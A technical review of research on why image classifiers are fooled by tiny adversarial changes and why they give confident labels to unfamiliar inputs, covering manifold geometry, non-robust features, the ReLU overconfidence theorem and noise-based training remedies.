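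High codimension gives an attacker many directions to try, but a classifier can still be robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust if the examples are dense enough. The density needed depends on the dimension of the surface, not the surrounding space. Classifiers can also fail when codimension is low. Gilmer and colleagues used spheres with a codimension of 1, and attacks that stayed on the spheres still found errors.

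The safest boundary also depends on how people measure a change to the input. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the best boundary against changes limited in L2 norm is a sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's construction, the best boundary against changes limited in L-infinity norm comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, measured in straight-line (L2) distance. They conclude that, in general, no single boundary is best for every norm.

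### Dimples around the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose how training could bring the boundary close to the data. In their account, a new network's boundary starts in a random position, and training moves it past the images that lie on the wrong side. The boundary first moves close to the image manifold, then develops shallow dents, or dimples, that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. They compare this to hammering a thin sheet of metal. A dimpled boundary is easier to produce than an upright one that winds between thousands of images. An attack then only has to move an image across the nearby boundary, so the change looks like faint noise and does not resemble the other class.

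The model rests on three testable claims: natural images lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, the decision boundary passes very close to this manifold, and the network's confidence changes fastest in a direction roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues treat the first claim as common knowledge and the second as equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. That fact is weaker than the second claim, because a boundary can pass close to every image without following the manifold between them.

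They tested the third claim by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder. Around each image, they split the attack into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran attacks that had to stay on the manifold.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the attack, divided by the length of its part along the manifold | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
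| The same ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of an attack restricted to the manifold, compared with an unrestricted one | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Share of the attack's effect on the logits produced by the part along the manifold | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Shamir and colleagues read these results as strong support for their model, but a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a thin manifold. The attacks were slightly more perpendicular than a random direction on CIFAR-10 and less perpendicular on the other two collections. The last two rows add little independent evidence, because their values are close to what one would calculate from the first row for a flat boundary. With a flat boundary, an attack restricted to the manifold would have to be longer by exactly the ratio in the first row. The part of an unrestricted attack along the manifold would produce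 a share of the effect equal to 1 divided by the square of that ratio, or about 7, 3 and 3 per cent. For photographs, the data therefore support Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's point about the number of directions better than they support a special preference for perpendicular ones.

Artificial data gave clearer evidence for such a preference. Shamir and colleagues generated points on 128-dimensional surfaces in 3,072 dimensions, where a random direction has a ratio of 4.9. The average ratios were 33 and 18 on two kinds of curved surface. On a flat surface the ratio was 1, because the network could separate the classes along the surface, so dimples had no advantage. The boundary also moved towards CIFAR-10 images in the first rounds of training and then stayed at roughly the same distance, as the model predicts.

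Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, which is the strongest objection to any account based on leaving it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Stutz and colleagues for this finding. Shamir and colleagues' restricted attacks also suggest this. On ImageNet their average length was 0.85, about half a brightness level per number, which is too small to see. On MNIST, but not ImageNet, some made real changes, such as adding a loop that turned a 7 into a 9. The autoencoder only approximates the manifold, so the invisible ImageNet changes may have left the true one slightly. But if they stayed on it, attacks don't need to leave the manifold, although leaving it makes them shorter.

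### Useful features that people cannot see

Another possibility is that adversarial changes alter something that really helps to classify photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. Ordinary training favours features only for their usefulness, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

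A small example shows why a good classifier would rely on a fragile feature. Suppose cats average 1 on coordinate A and 0.02 on coordinate B, and dogs average −1 and −0.02. The standard deviation within each class is 1 for A and 0.01 for B. A classifier that uses only A is right 84 per cent of the time, and the best classifier that uses both is right 99 per cent of the time. The better classifier gives B 200 times the weight of A. As a result, a change of 0.025 in B moves an average cat across its boundary, while the classifier that uses only A would require a change of 1 in A. The better classifier's boundary is strongly tilted along a direction of low variance, but this tilt improves accuracy and is not a result of overfitting.

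Ilyas and colleagues study a general version of this example with two bell-shaped clouds of data. They prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. One is the L2 norm, which is used to limit the size of the attacker's changes. Under the other, a step is large if the data rarely vary that far in its direction. Training against attacks produces a compromise between the two measures, which makes the classifier less sensitive to some useful directions.

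Their best-known experiment tests whether real photographs contain fragile features:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a set of photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until this network gave it a chosen wrong label.
3. They made that wrong label the photograph's official label, so that a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

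They chose each wrong label at random in one version and gave every image in a class the same wrong label in the other. The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

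The new network trained on the fixed version was right on 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, more than four times the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In that version every dog, for example, was labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes should have called ordinary dogs cats and got almost everything wrong. The network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

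In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and changed it until the two produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on the changed photographs in the ordinary way had good accuracy and resisted attacks on ordinary test images. When they made the changes using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the data was therefore enough to change how robust the network became.

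The main difficulty with the relabelling experiment is that the alterations were made using a trained network, so they contain information about its boundary as well as about the photographs. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain the result without fragile features. They argue that the attack raises birds through the boundary until the first network classifies them as cats, and lowers cats until it classifies them as deer. The second network's boundary must then lie below the raised birds and above the lowered cats. This places it just above ordinary birds and just below ordinary cats, where the first network's boundary already ran. They add that their explanation does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.

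Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Goh's finding that visible features leak slightly into the version with random labels, which could slightly raise a network's accuracy. In the fixed version, visible features point to the wrong class, so they should lower accuracy. Fragile features cannot account for every adversarial example, because Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights.

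Fragile features may be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of them are small, highly predictive parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, networks use some of the same evidence as people but put far too much weight on small pieces of it.

### The set of images a network is confident about

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in how many images a network accepts as examples of a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which it gives "cat" a probability above 90 per cent. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it, whereas the set of images people would call cats extends in far fewer.

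To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the probability of "cat". They clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step and stop when the probability passes 90 per cent. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways, using up to a million samples.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the cloud spreads over different directions. If its variances along its principal axes are λ₁, …, λ_D, the ratio is

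(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

A cloud with equal variance in every direction has a ratio of *D*, and one that varies along a single line has a ratio of 1. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give a ratio of 2.2, since the third direction adds little.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the cloud's dimension on a small scale. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples fill *d* dimensions evenly, the share of samples whose ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−*d*). A quarter of the ratios exceed 2 when *d* is 2, but only about one in a million do when *d* is 20. The method finds the *d* that best fits the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with *d*, so for large dimensions it gives only a lower limit.

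For an ordinary network with 94.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the second method gave a dimension of at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

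They use an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, to show how dimension could affect distance. Suppose it has *d* dimensions, lies in a cube with *D* dimensions and has its centre at a random point. The average squared distance from another random point in the cube is then approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, each of which contributes 1/6, as it does for two random points. The second term measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge within its own directions. With 20 dimensions, the squared distance is at least 509. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and half-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, they report about 50. The formula itself gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

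Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70 per cent. More robust networks had confident sets with lower estimated dimension, and the sampling procedure had to move random noise further to reach them. The squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs of other classes also rose with robustness but were slightly shorter. Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. For a few of their classes with the lowest dimensions, such as horse, dog and deer, the procedure turned noise into recognisable pictures.

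### Does the dimension measure what it should?

The ellipsoid formula shows that dimension alone does not bring a set close to every image. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions but *R* is 1, the average squared distance is 468, not much less than the 512 between two random points. The argument therefore depends on the confident set's size as well as its dimension. A tangle of thin tubes could also pass close to every image while taking up almost no volume.

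The comparison with people has a similar problem, because it samples the network's set with noise and the human set with photographs. People still see a cat in a photograph after imperceptible noise is added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images they accept also has all 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs are only a small sample of that set. They belong to the network's set too, since ordinary networks often give correctly classified photographs a confidence of 95 per cent or more. Sampling the network's set at those photographs would give a participation ratio of about 10, the same as for people. Part of the gap between 3,060 and 10 therefore comes from the difference in sampling.

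The starting images also affect the estimate for the network. A million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The ordinary network's figure is almost identical, at about 3,060, because its confident set lies so close to random noise that the procedure barely changes the starting images and so preserves their dimension. The correlation between dimension and distance across the 18 networks is therefore partly built into the method, since larger changes can remove more of the original noise. A test on CLIP fits this explanation. The images that CLIP matched to a meaningful description and those it matched to a string of random letters had practically the same estimated dimension.

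A blogger tried other starting points in an unreviewed post. Starting from a plain colour instead of noise gave estimates of about 3 for the participation ratio and 13 for the two-nearest-neighbours method. A plain colour has only three adjustable numbers, so this result, too, may reflect the starting images. Adding noise to photographs that people could still recognise raised both estimates for human perception to about 250. These figures need independent confirmation, but they agree with the arithmetic above. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their procedure from real photographs, but they report only the distances, not the dimensions.

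The 90 per cent threshold also complicates the comparison, because it includes most of the CIFAR-10 photographs that an ordinary network classifies correctly but excludes most of those that a robust network classifies correctly. Robust networks typically give their correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60 to 70 per cent. A stricter threshold makes a set smaller and harder to reach, so some of the difference between ordinary and robust networks may come from how they scale their confidence.

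The finding about distance still holds despite these objections. In an ordinary network, every class has a region of high confidence very close to random noise and to photographs of other classes. Adversarial training moves these regions farther away. This finding goes further than showing that a boundary is nearby, because it covers every class and requires high confidence, but it does not show that high dimension causes the closeness.

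### Changing how the network learns

If the training procedure is at fault, a different procedure should give better results on the same data. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame end-to-end training, which adjusts all layers together to reduce the error of the final answer. They instead train one layer at a time, freezing each before training the next. They train each layer to keep images of different classes slightly farther apart than images of the same class, by a set ratio, and to let a simple classifier predict the labels.

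On MNIST and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, their networks were about as accurate as ones trained end to end and lost accuracy more slowly under attack. The deeper layers were the most robust. But these were small, fully connected networks, and the main tests used only random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method. A network can resist that method even when the decision boundary is close, because its slope at the original image may not point towards the boundary.

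*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines the "escape energy" of an image as the smallest permitted change that takes it to the decision boundary. For any limit δ, the images with an escape energy of at most δ form the escape set, and the probability of drawing an image from that set measures how much of the data is vulnerable. A particular attack may fail to reach the boundary even when the image is in the escape set, so Ren and colleagues have shown that one attack succeeds less often, but not that the escape set is smaller. Huang describes his theory as structural rather than algorithmic, so it is a way to organise the other explanations, not another proposed cause.

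### Where the explanations make different predictions

Testing an adversarial change on a second network helps identify its cause. A change that exploits an accidental tilt or a blind spot in one set of weights should rarely fool an independently trained network, whereas one that exploits a real pattern in the data often should, especially if the second network learns similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that attacks on a ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned best from the relabelled images. The MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that both causes contribute, since their attacks transferred well only after being enlarged. The dimpled manifold model does not yet explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call its main remaining mystery.

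The explanations also differ on whether making a network robust should lower its accuracy. Better regularisation should remove accidental tilts without reducing accuracy, whereas giving up useful features should usually reduce it. The adversarially trained networks of Paiton and colleagues lost about four percentage points of accuracy, which is evidence against accidental tilts as the only cause. The loss does not favour features over dimples, because Shamir and colleagues also expect deeper dimples to be harder to learn. If Ren and colleagues' networks stayed accurate and robust on full-colour photographs under the best attacks available, that would be strong evidence that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy.

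If networks are vulnerable mainly to changes that move inputs off the data manifold, adversarial examples for more robust networks should lie closer to it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance, and reports that training with stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to an estimate of the manifold. Shamir and colleagues' account also implies that moving each input back onto the manifold before classifying it should undo most attacks. Fragile features could survive that step, because patterns found in real photographs can lie on the manifold.

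A stricter test of fragile features is whether they are useful outside the task that produced them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features are as useful as natural image features, a network should learn good general representations of images from them alone. Failure would suggest that a new network trained on the relabelled images mainly learns an earlier classifier's decision boundary.

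The perceptual-manifold account makes the most direct prediction about cause. Training a network to shrink the dimension of its confident sets, without showing it any attacked images, should increase its robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. A fair test would also need to sample the sets from several kinds of starting image and check that the training had not simply lowered the network's confidence everywhere.

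## Why are networks confident about unfamiliar inputs?

An adversarial example usually starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly, but networks also give confident labels to images that are unlike anything in their training data. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that a network's logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. The other is that a network reduces every input to a few hundred numbers, and an unfamiliar input can produce nearly the same numbers as a familiar one. A theorem supports the first explanation, but it concerns inputs whose pixel values are too large for a valid image. The second explanation appears to matter more for real photographs.

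### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that people cannot recognize but a network labels with near certainty. For each class, their program stored the image that had received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly made random changes to a copy of a stored image and ran the copy through the network. If the copy scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, the copy replaced it. The program selected images only by the network's confidence, so they did not have to look like their labels.

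The program built images in two ways. In the first, an image started as random static and each pixel value could change independently. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. Nguyen and colleagues used both methods on LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94 per cent of MNIST digits, and on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

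| Network and type of image | Generations of breeding | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was 99 per cent confident in static images for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, but it was about as confident in the patterns as in natural photographs. A third method started from the average ImageNet picture and followed the gradient to increase the network's confidence. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence.

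Many of the patterns contained fragments of the object in the label. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The same fragment often appeared many times, and removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Networks are trained to tell classes apart, and they can do this well by detecting distinctive fragments without detecting the rest of the object. Different networks also learn some of the same fragments. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 per cent of the patterns bred on another network, GoogLeNet, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

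Nguyen and colleagues suggested a geometric reason. A classifier divides all of input space among its classes, so the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish. An image in that region can be far from both the boundary and the training data.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. This failed on MNIST, where fooling images made up a quarter of the training set after 15 rounds of breeding and retraining, but the program could still breed new ones that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise how the program drew its pictures. It also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred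 using the same kind of pattern.

### Why confidence can grow without limit

An input's position deep inside a region does not by itself explain high confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input *x*, multiplying *x* by a large enough number *t* brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

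The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network's logits are an affine function of the input, V*x* + *a*, wherever the same units stay positive. Here V is a table of weights and *a* is a list of constants. The inputs that share one pattern of positive units form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. A network with *N* units has at most 2^*N* patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite.

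As *t* grows, the point *tx* moves along a ray that starts at the origin, which for images is an all-black picture. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot return. Because there are finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually stay in one.

In that last polytope, the logit of class *k* is *t*(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ is the row of V for that class. The gap between classes *k* and *j* is

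*t*(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ)·*x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ).

If *v*ₖ·*x* is larger than the same product for every other class, class *k*'s lead over each of them grows in proportion to *t*. The softmax probability of class *k* is 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where each gap is its lead over one other class. As *t* grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1. The argument fails only if two rows of V are identical or *x* points in one of the rare directions where the two largest products tie. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

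Suppose that a network has two classes, the ray is already in its last polytope and the constants are negligible. Scaling up the input then widens the logit gap in proportion and raises the confidence, although it adds no evidence for the answer. If the gap is 2 at the original input, the confidence is 88 per cent. At three times the input, the gap is 6 and the confidence is 99.8 per cent. At ten times the input, the gap is 20 and the confidence is about two parts in a billion below 1.

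Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only raises the input size at which confidence becomes high. With a divisor of 10, the gap of 2 becomes 0.2 and the confidence drops to 55 per cent. But if the input is multiplied by thirty, the gap is 60, which the divisor reduces to 6, and the confidence is 99.8 per cent. Rejecting answers with low confidence doesn't help either, because these inputs have the highest confidence.

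Other designs behave differently. A radial-basis network compares the input with each training example *x*ₗ and gives class *k* the logit

Σₗ *w*ₖₗ·exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ₗ‖²),

where *w*ₖₗ is a weight and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every example, all the terms are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/*K* once the distance *r* to the nearest example satisfies

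*r*² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(*A* / ln(1 + *K*ε)),

where *A* is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 100, every probability is between 9 and 11 per cent beyond a distance of 2.64.

However, that example would make a poor classifier of photographs. CIFAR-10 test images are on average about 5.3 from the convex hull of the training images, and at least that far on average from the nearest training image, so the network would have low confidence on many new photographs. A smaller γ would make it confident farther from the training images, but pixel distance does not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues call proving a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

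The theorem also doesn't cover every modern network. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be high, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two classes already gives 99.995 per cent. Smooth alternatives to the ReLU need their own analysis, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference*. They measured the output of a network using one of these, the GELU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though the GELU itself levels off at zero on one side and approaches a straight line on the other.

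### Images cannot grow without limit

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. In random static, the largest of the 3,072 values averages 0.9997, so multiplying the image by even 1.001 usually pushes at least one value above 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up static until a network was 99.9 per cent confident, which took the inputs outside the range of real images. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

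The same procedure can still lead to valid images that fool a network. Hein and colleagues took the scaled static and lowered every value above 1 to 1. In all four cases, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95 per cent confidence to at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about 88 per cent of the values become exactly 1, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks. The proof does not cover these images, because capping the values moves them off the ray. Ordinary networks can therefore be badly overconfident inside the cube of possible images too, at least on pictures this strange.

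### How well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images

In practice, a network's confidence helps a good deal in spotting unfamiliar images, so it has some use even away from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) sets out to explain why.

The AUROC is the usual measure of how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. It is the share of pairs, one image of each kind, in which the unfamiliar image gets lower confidence. Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.90 and 0.60. The unfamiliar image has lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.90 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence has an AUROC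 between 75 and 99 per cent across image collections and network designs, and that methods built to detect unfamiliar images typically add only 1 to 5 points.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a network is very confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0 per cent on house numbers. The AUROC was 85 per cent, but a confidence threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images would also accept 78 per cent of the house numbers.

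### Why a two-dimensional picture misleads

Many papers illustrate overconfidence with a plot of two clusters of points, where the network's confidence rises steadily in almost every direction away from them. Pearce and colleagues argue that this failure occurs because the example is so simple. The most obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions is to magnify a training point, which is the case the theorem covers, but unfamiliar photographs are not magnified versions of familiar ones. A two-dimensional input also has no features for the network to extract, so the last hidden layer holds little more than a stretched copy of the input.

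On images, a deep network acts as a filter. Its units respond to patterns that help to tell the training classes apart, such as a wheel or an ear. An image from elsewhere contains few of these, so it tends to produce weaker activity in the last hidden layer, or combinations of activity that the training images rarely produced. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect in an approximate formula for the confidence:

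1 / (1 + (*K* − 1)·exp(−‖*z*‖·(1/(*K* − 1) + cos θ))).

Here *z* is the list of numbers in the last hidden layer, ‖*z*‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between *z* and the weights of the leading class. The length measures how strongly the input activates the features, and cos θ measures how closely the combination of features matches that class. Lowering either lowers the confidence.

In one experiment, a network trained on three MNIST digits was tested on Fashion MNIST. One of the digits gave a length of 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64, for which the formula gives a confidence above 99.99 per cent. One item of clothing gave a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25, for which the formula gives 61 per cent; the network's actual confidence was 56 per cent. The filter is imperfect, though. When the network was trained on clothing and tested on digits instead, one of the four example digits received a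 confidence that rounds to 100 per cent.

The formula assumes that the weight lists for the classes all have the same length and point as far apart as possible, which for three classes means 120 degrees. Trained networks come close to this, although related classes such as dog breeds lie somewhat closer together. The arrangement strongly affects how well a network separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights in several layouts and trained the rest of the network on three digits. Accuracy was above 99 per cent with every layout, but the AUROC for telling the digits from clothing was 98.9 per cent with evenly spread weights and only 70 to 74 per cent with three uneven layouts.

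To test the filter on more than one unfamiliar collection, they shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, which allows 2^81 possible images (about 2.4 × 10^24). They trained a network on the small digits, ran 2^27 random images (about 134 million) through it, and looked at the five images it most confidently assigned to each digit. All of these were noisy but contained shapes that resembled that digit.

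This is good evidence against the idea that confidence is arbitrary everywhere outside the training data, but it is much weaker as a search for failures. The sample covers about one possible image in 18 quadrillion, and its images are much alike. Nearly all have between 27 and 54 white pixels out of 81 (the mean is 40.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5), and almost blank images practically never occur. Nguyen and colleagues' breeding program searched specifically for high confidence and found it within 50 generations on full-size digits, much as a deliberate attack finds a nearby boundary that random noise misses.

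### Different images, same features

When a network is confident about an unfamiliar photograph, its logits may have grown too large, or it may have lost the information that made the photograph different. Pearce and colleagues call this loss of information "feature overlap". ResNet18, for example, turns 3,072 input numbers into 512 features. Within any one polytope, the features are an affine function of the input, so the input can move in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing any of them. If a boot and a digit produce the same features, any score calculated from those features will be the same for both.

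To compare the two causes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They gave each image a softmax score, the entropy of its softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. They also gave it a density score, which measures how common its last-layer features are among the training images, using a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the training features. An image with unusual features but large logits looks familiar by the softmax score but not by the density score, so they attribute the difference between the two AUROCs to extrapolation. They attribute the density score's remaining errors to feature overlap.

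| Trained on | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table gives 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the figure should be 10.7. The AUROC is 89.3 per cent, which is 10.7 points below 100, and only that figure produces the printed average of 7.4. The table's caption also gives a different main cause for these networks, softmax saturation, in which probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. But the table lists the effect of saturation as zero for all five networks.

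Extrapolation accounts for most of the loss on the two greyscale collections and overlap for most of it on the three colour ones, a difference the averages hide. This division is also less precise than the decimals imply. Some training images are ambiguous and deserve low confidence, which makes them hard to separate from unfamiliar images by softmax score. The method counts this loss as extrapolation. If the fitted clouds describe the training features poorly, the method counts the resulting errors as overlap.

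Both problems nearly disappeared in a second experiment, which used a pre-trained network. Pearce and colleagues started with EfficientNetB1, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on one of five collections: satellite pictures, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. The average AUROC was 99.5 per cent with the softmax score and 100.0 per cent with feature density. A network that has learned to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object plausibly keeps more information about any image. But this experiment changed the collections as well as the network, and telling satellite pictures from pets is easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pre-training.

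### Training on noise

If ordinary training doesn't teach a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, one can add such inputs to the training data and penalize high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images. They made these by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. For these images, the loss was the logarithm of the highest class probability, which is smallest when all classes are equally likely. A stronger version changed each pixel value of a noise image by up to 0.3 to search for the image on which the network was most confident, then trained the network to be less confident on that image.

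The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10 per cent is the lowest possible.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst nearby noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

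Test error was 8.87 per cent with ordinary training or simple noise and 8.44 per cent with the stronger version, so lowering the confidence did not reduce accuracy. Simple noise training also lowered confidence on house numbers, but a small change to the noise brought the confidence back to almost 100 per cent. Neither version changed confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10.

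The stronger version also lowered the average confidence on adversarial photographs from 100 to 63 per cent, but it did not make them detectable. The AUROC for separating them from ordinary photographs was 51 per cent, which is practically chance.

The retrained networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem holds for them. Retraining raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3. With pixel values clipped to the valid range, retraining reduced the share of images above 95 per cent confidence from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2 per cent on SVHN.

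### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues changed the network so that the effect described by the theorem helps it recognise unfamiliar inputs. They added a class for these inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, but calculated its logit from the squares of the last-layer features, with positive weights. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to *t* and the extra one in proportion to *t*², so the extra logit eventually becomes the largest. For example, if the largest ordinary logit is 2*t* and the extra one is 0.1*t*² − 5, they are 2 and −4.9 at *t* = 1, so the network chooses the ordinary class. At *t* = 30 they are 60 and 85, so it chooses the extra class.

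Researchers trained a network's extra class on 300,000 assorted images and tested the network on static multiplied by 10,000. They set a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measured the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed it. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted all of the magnified static, while the network with the extra class accepted none.

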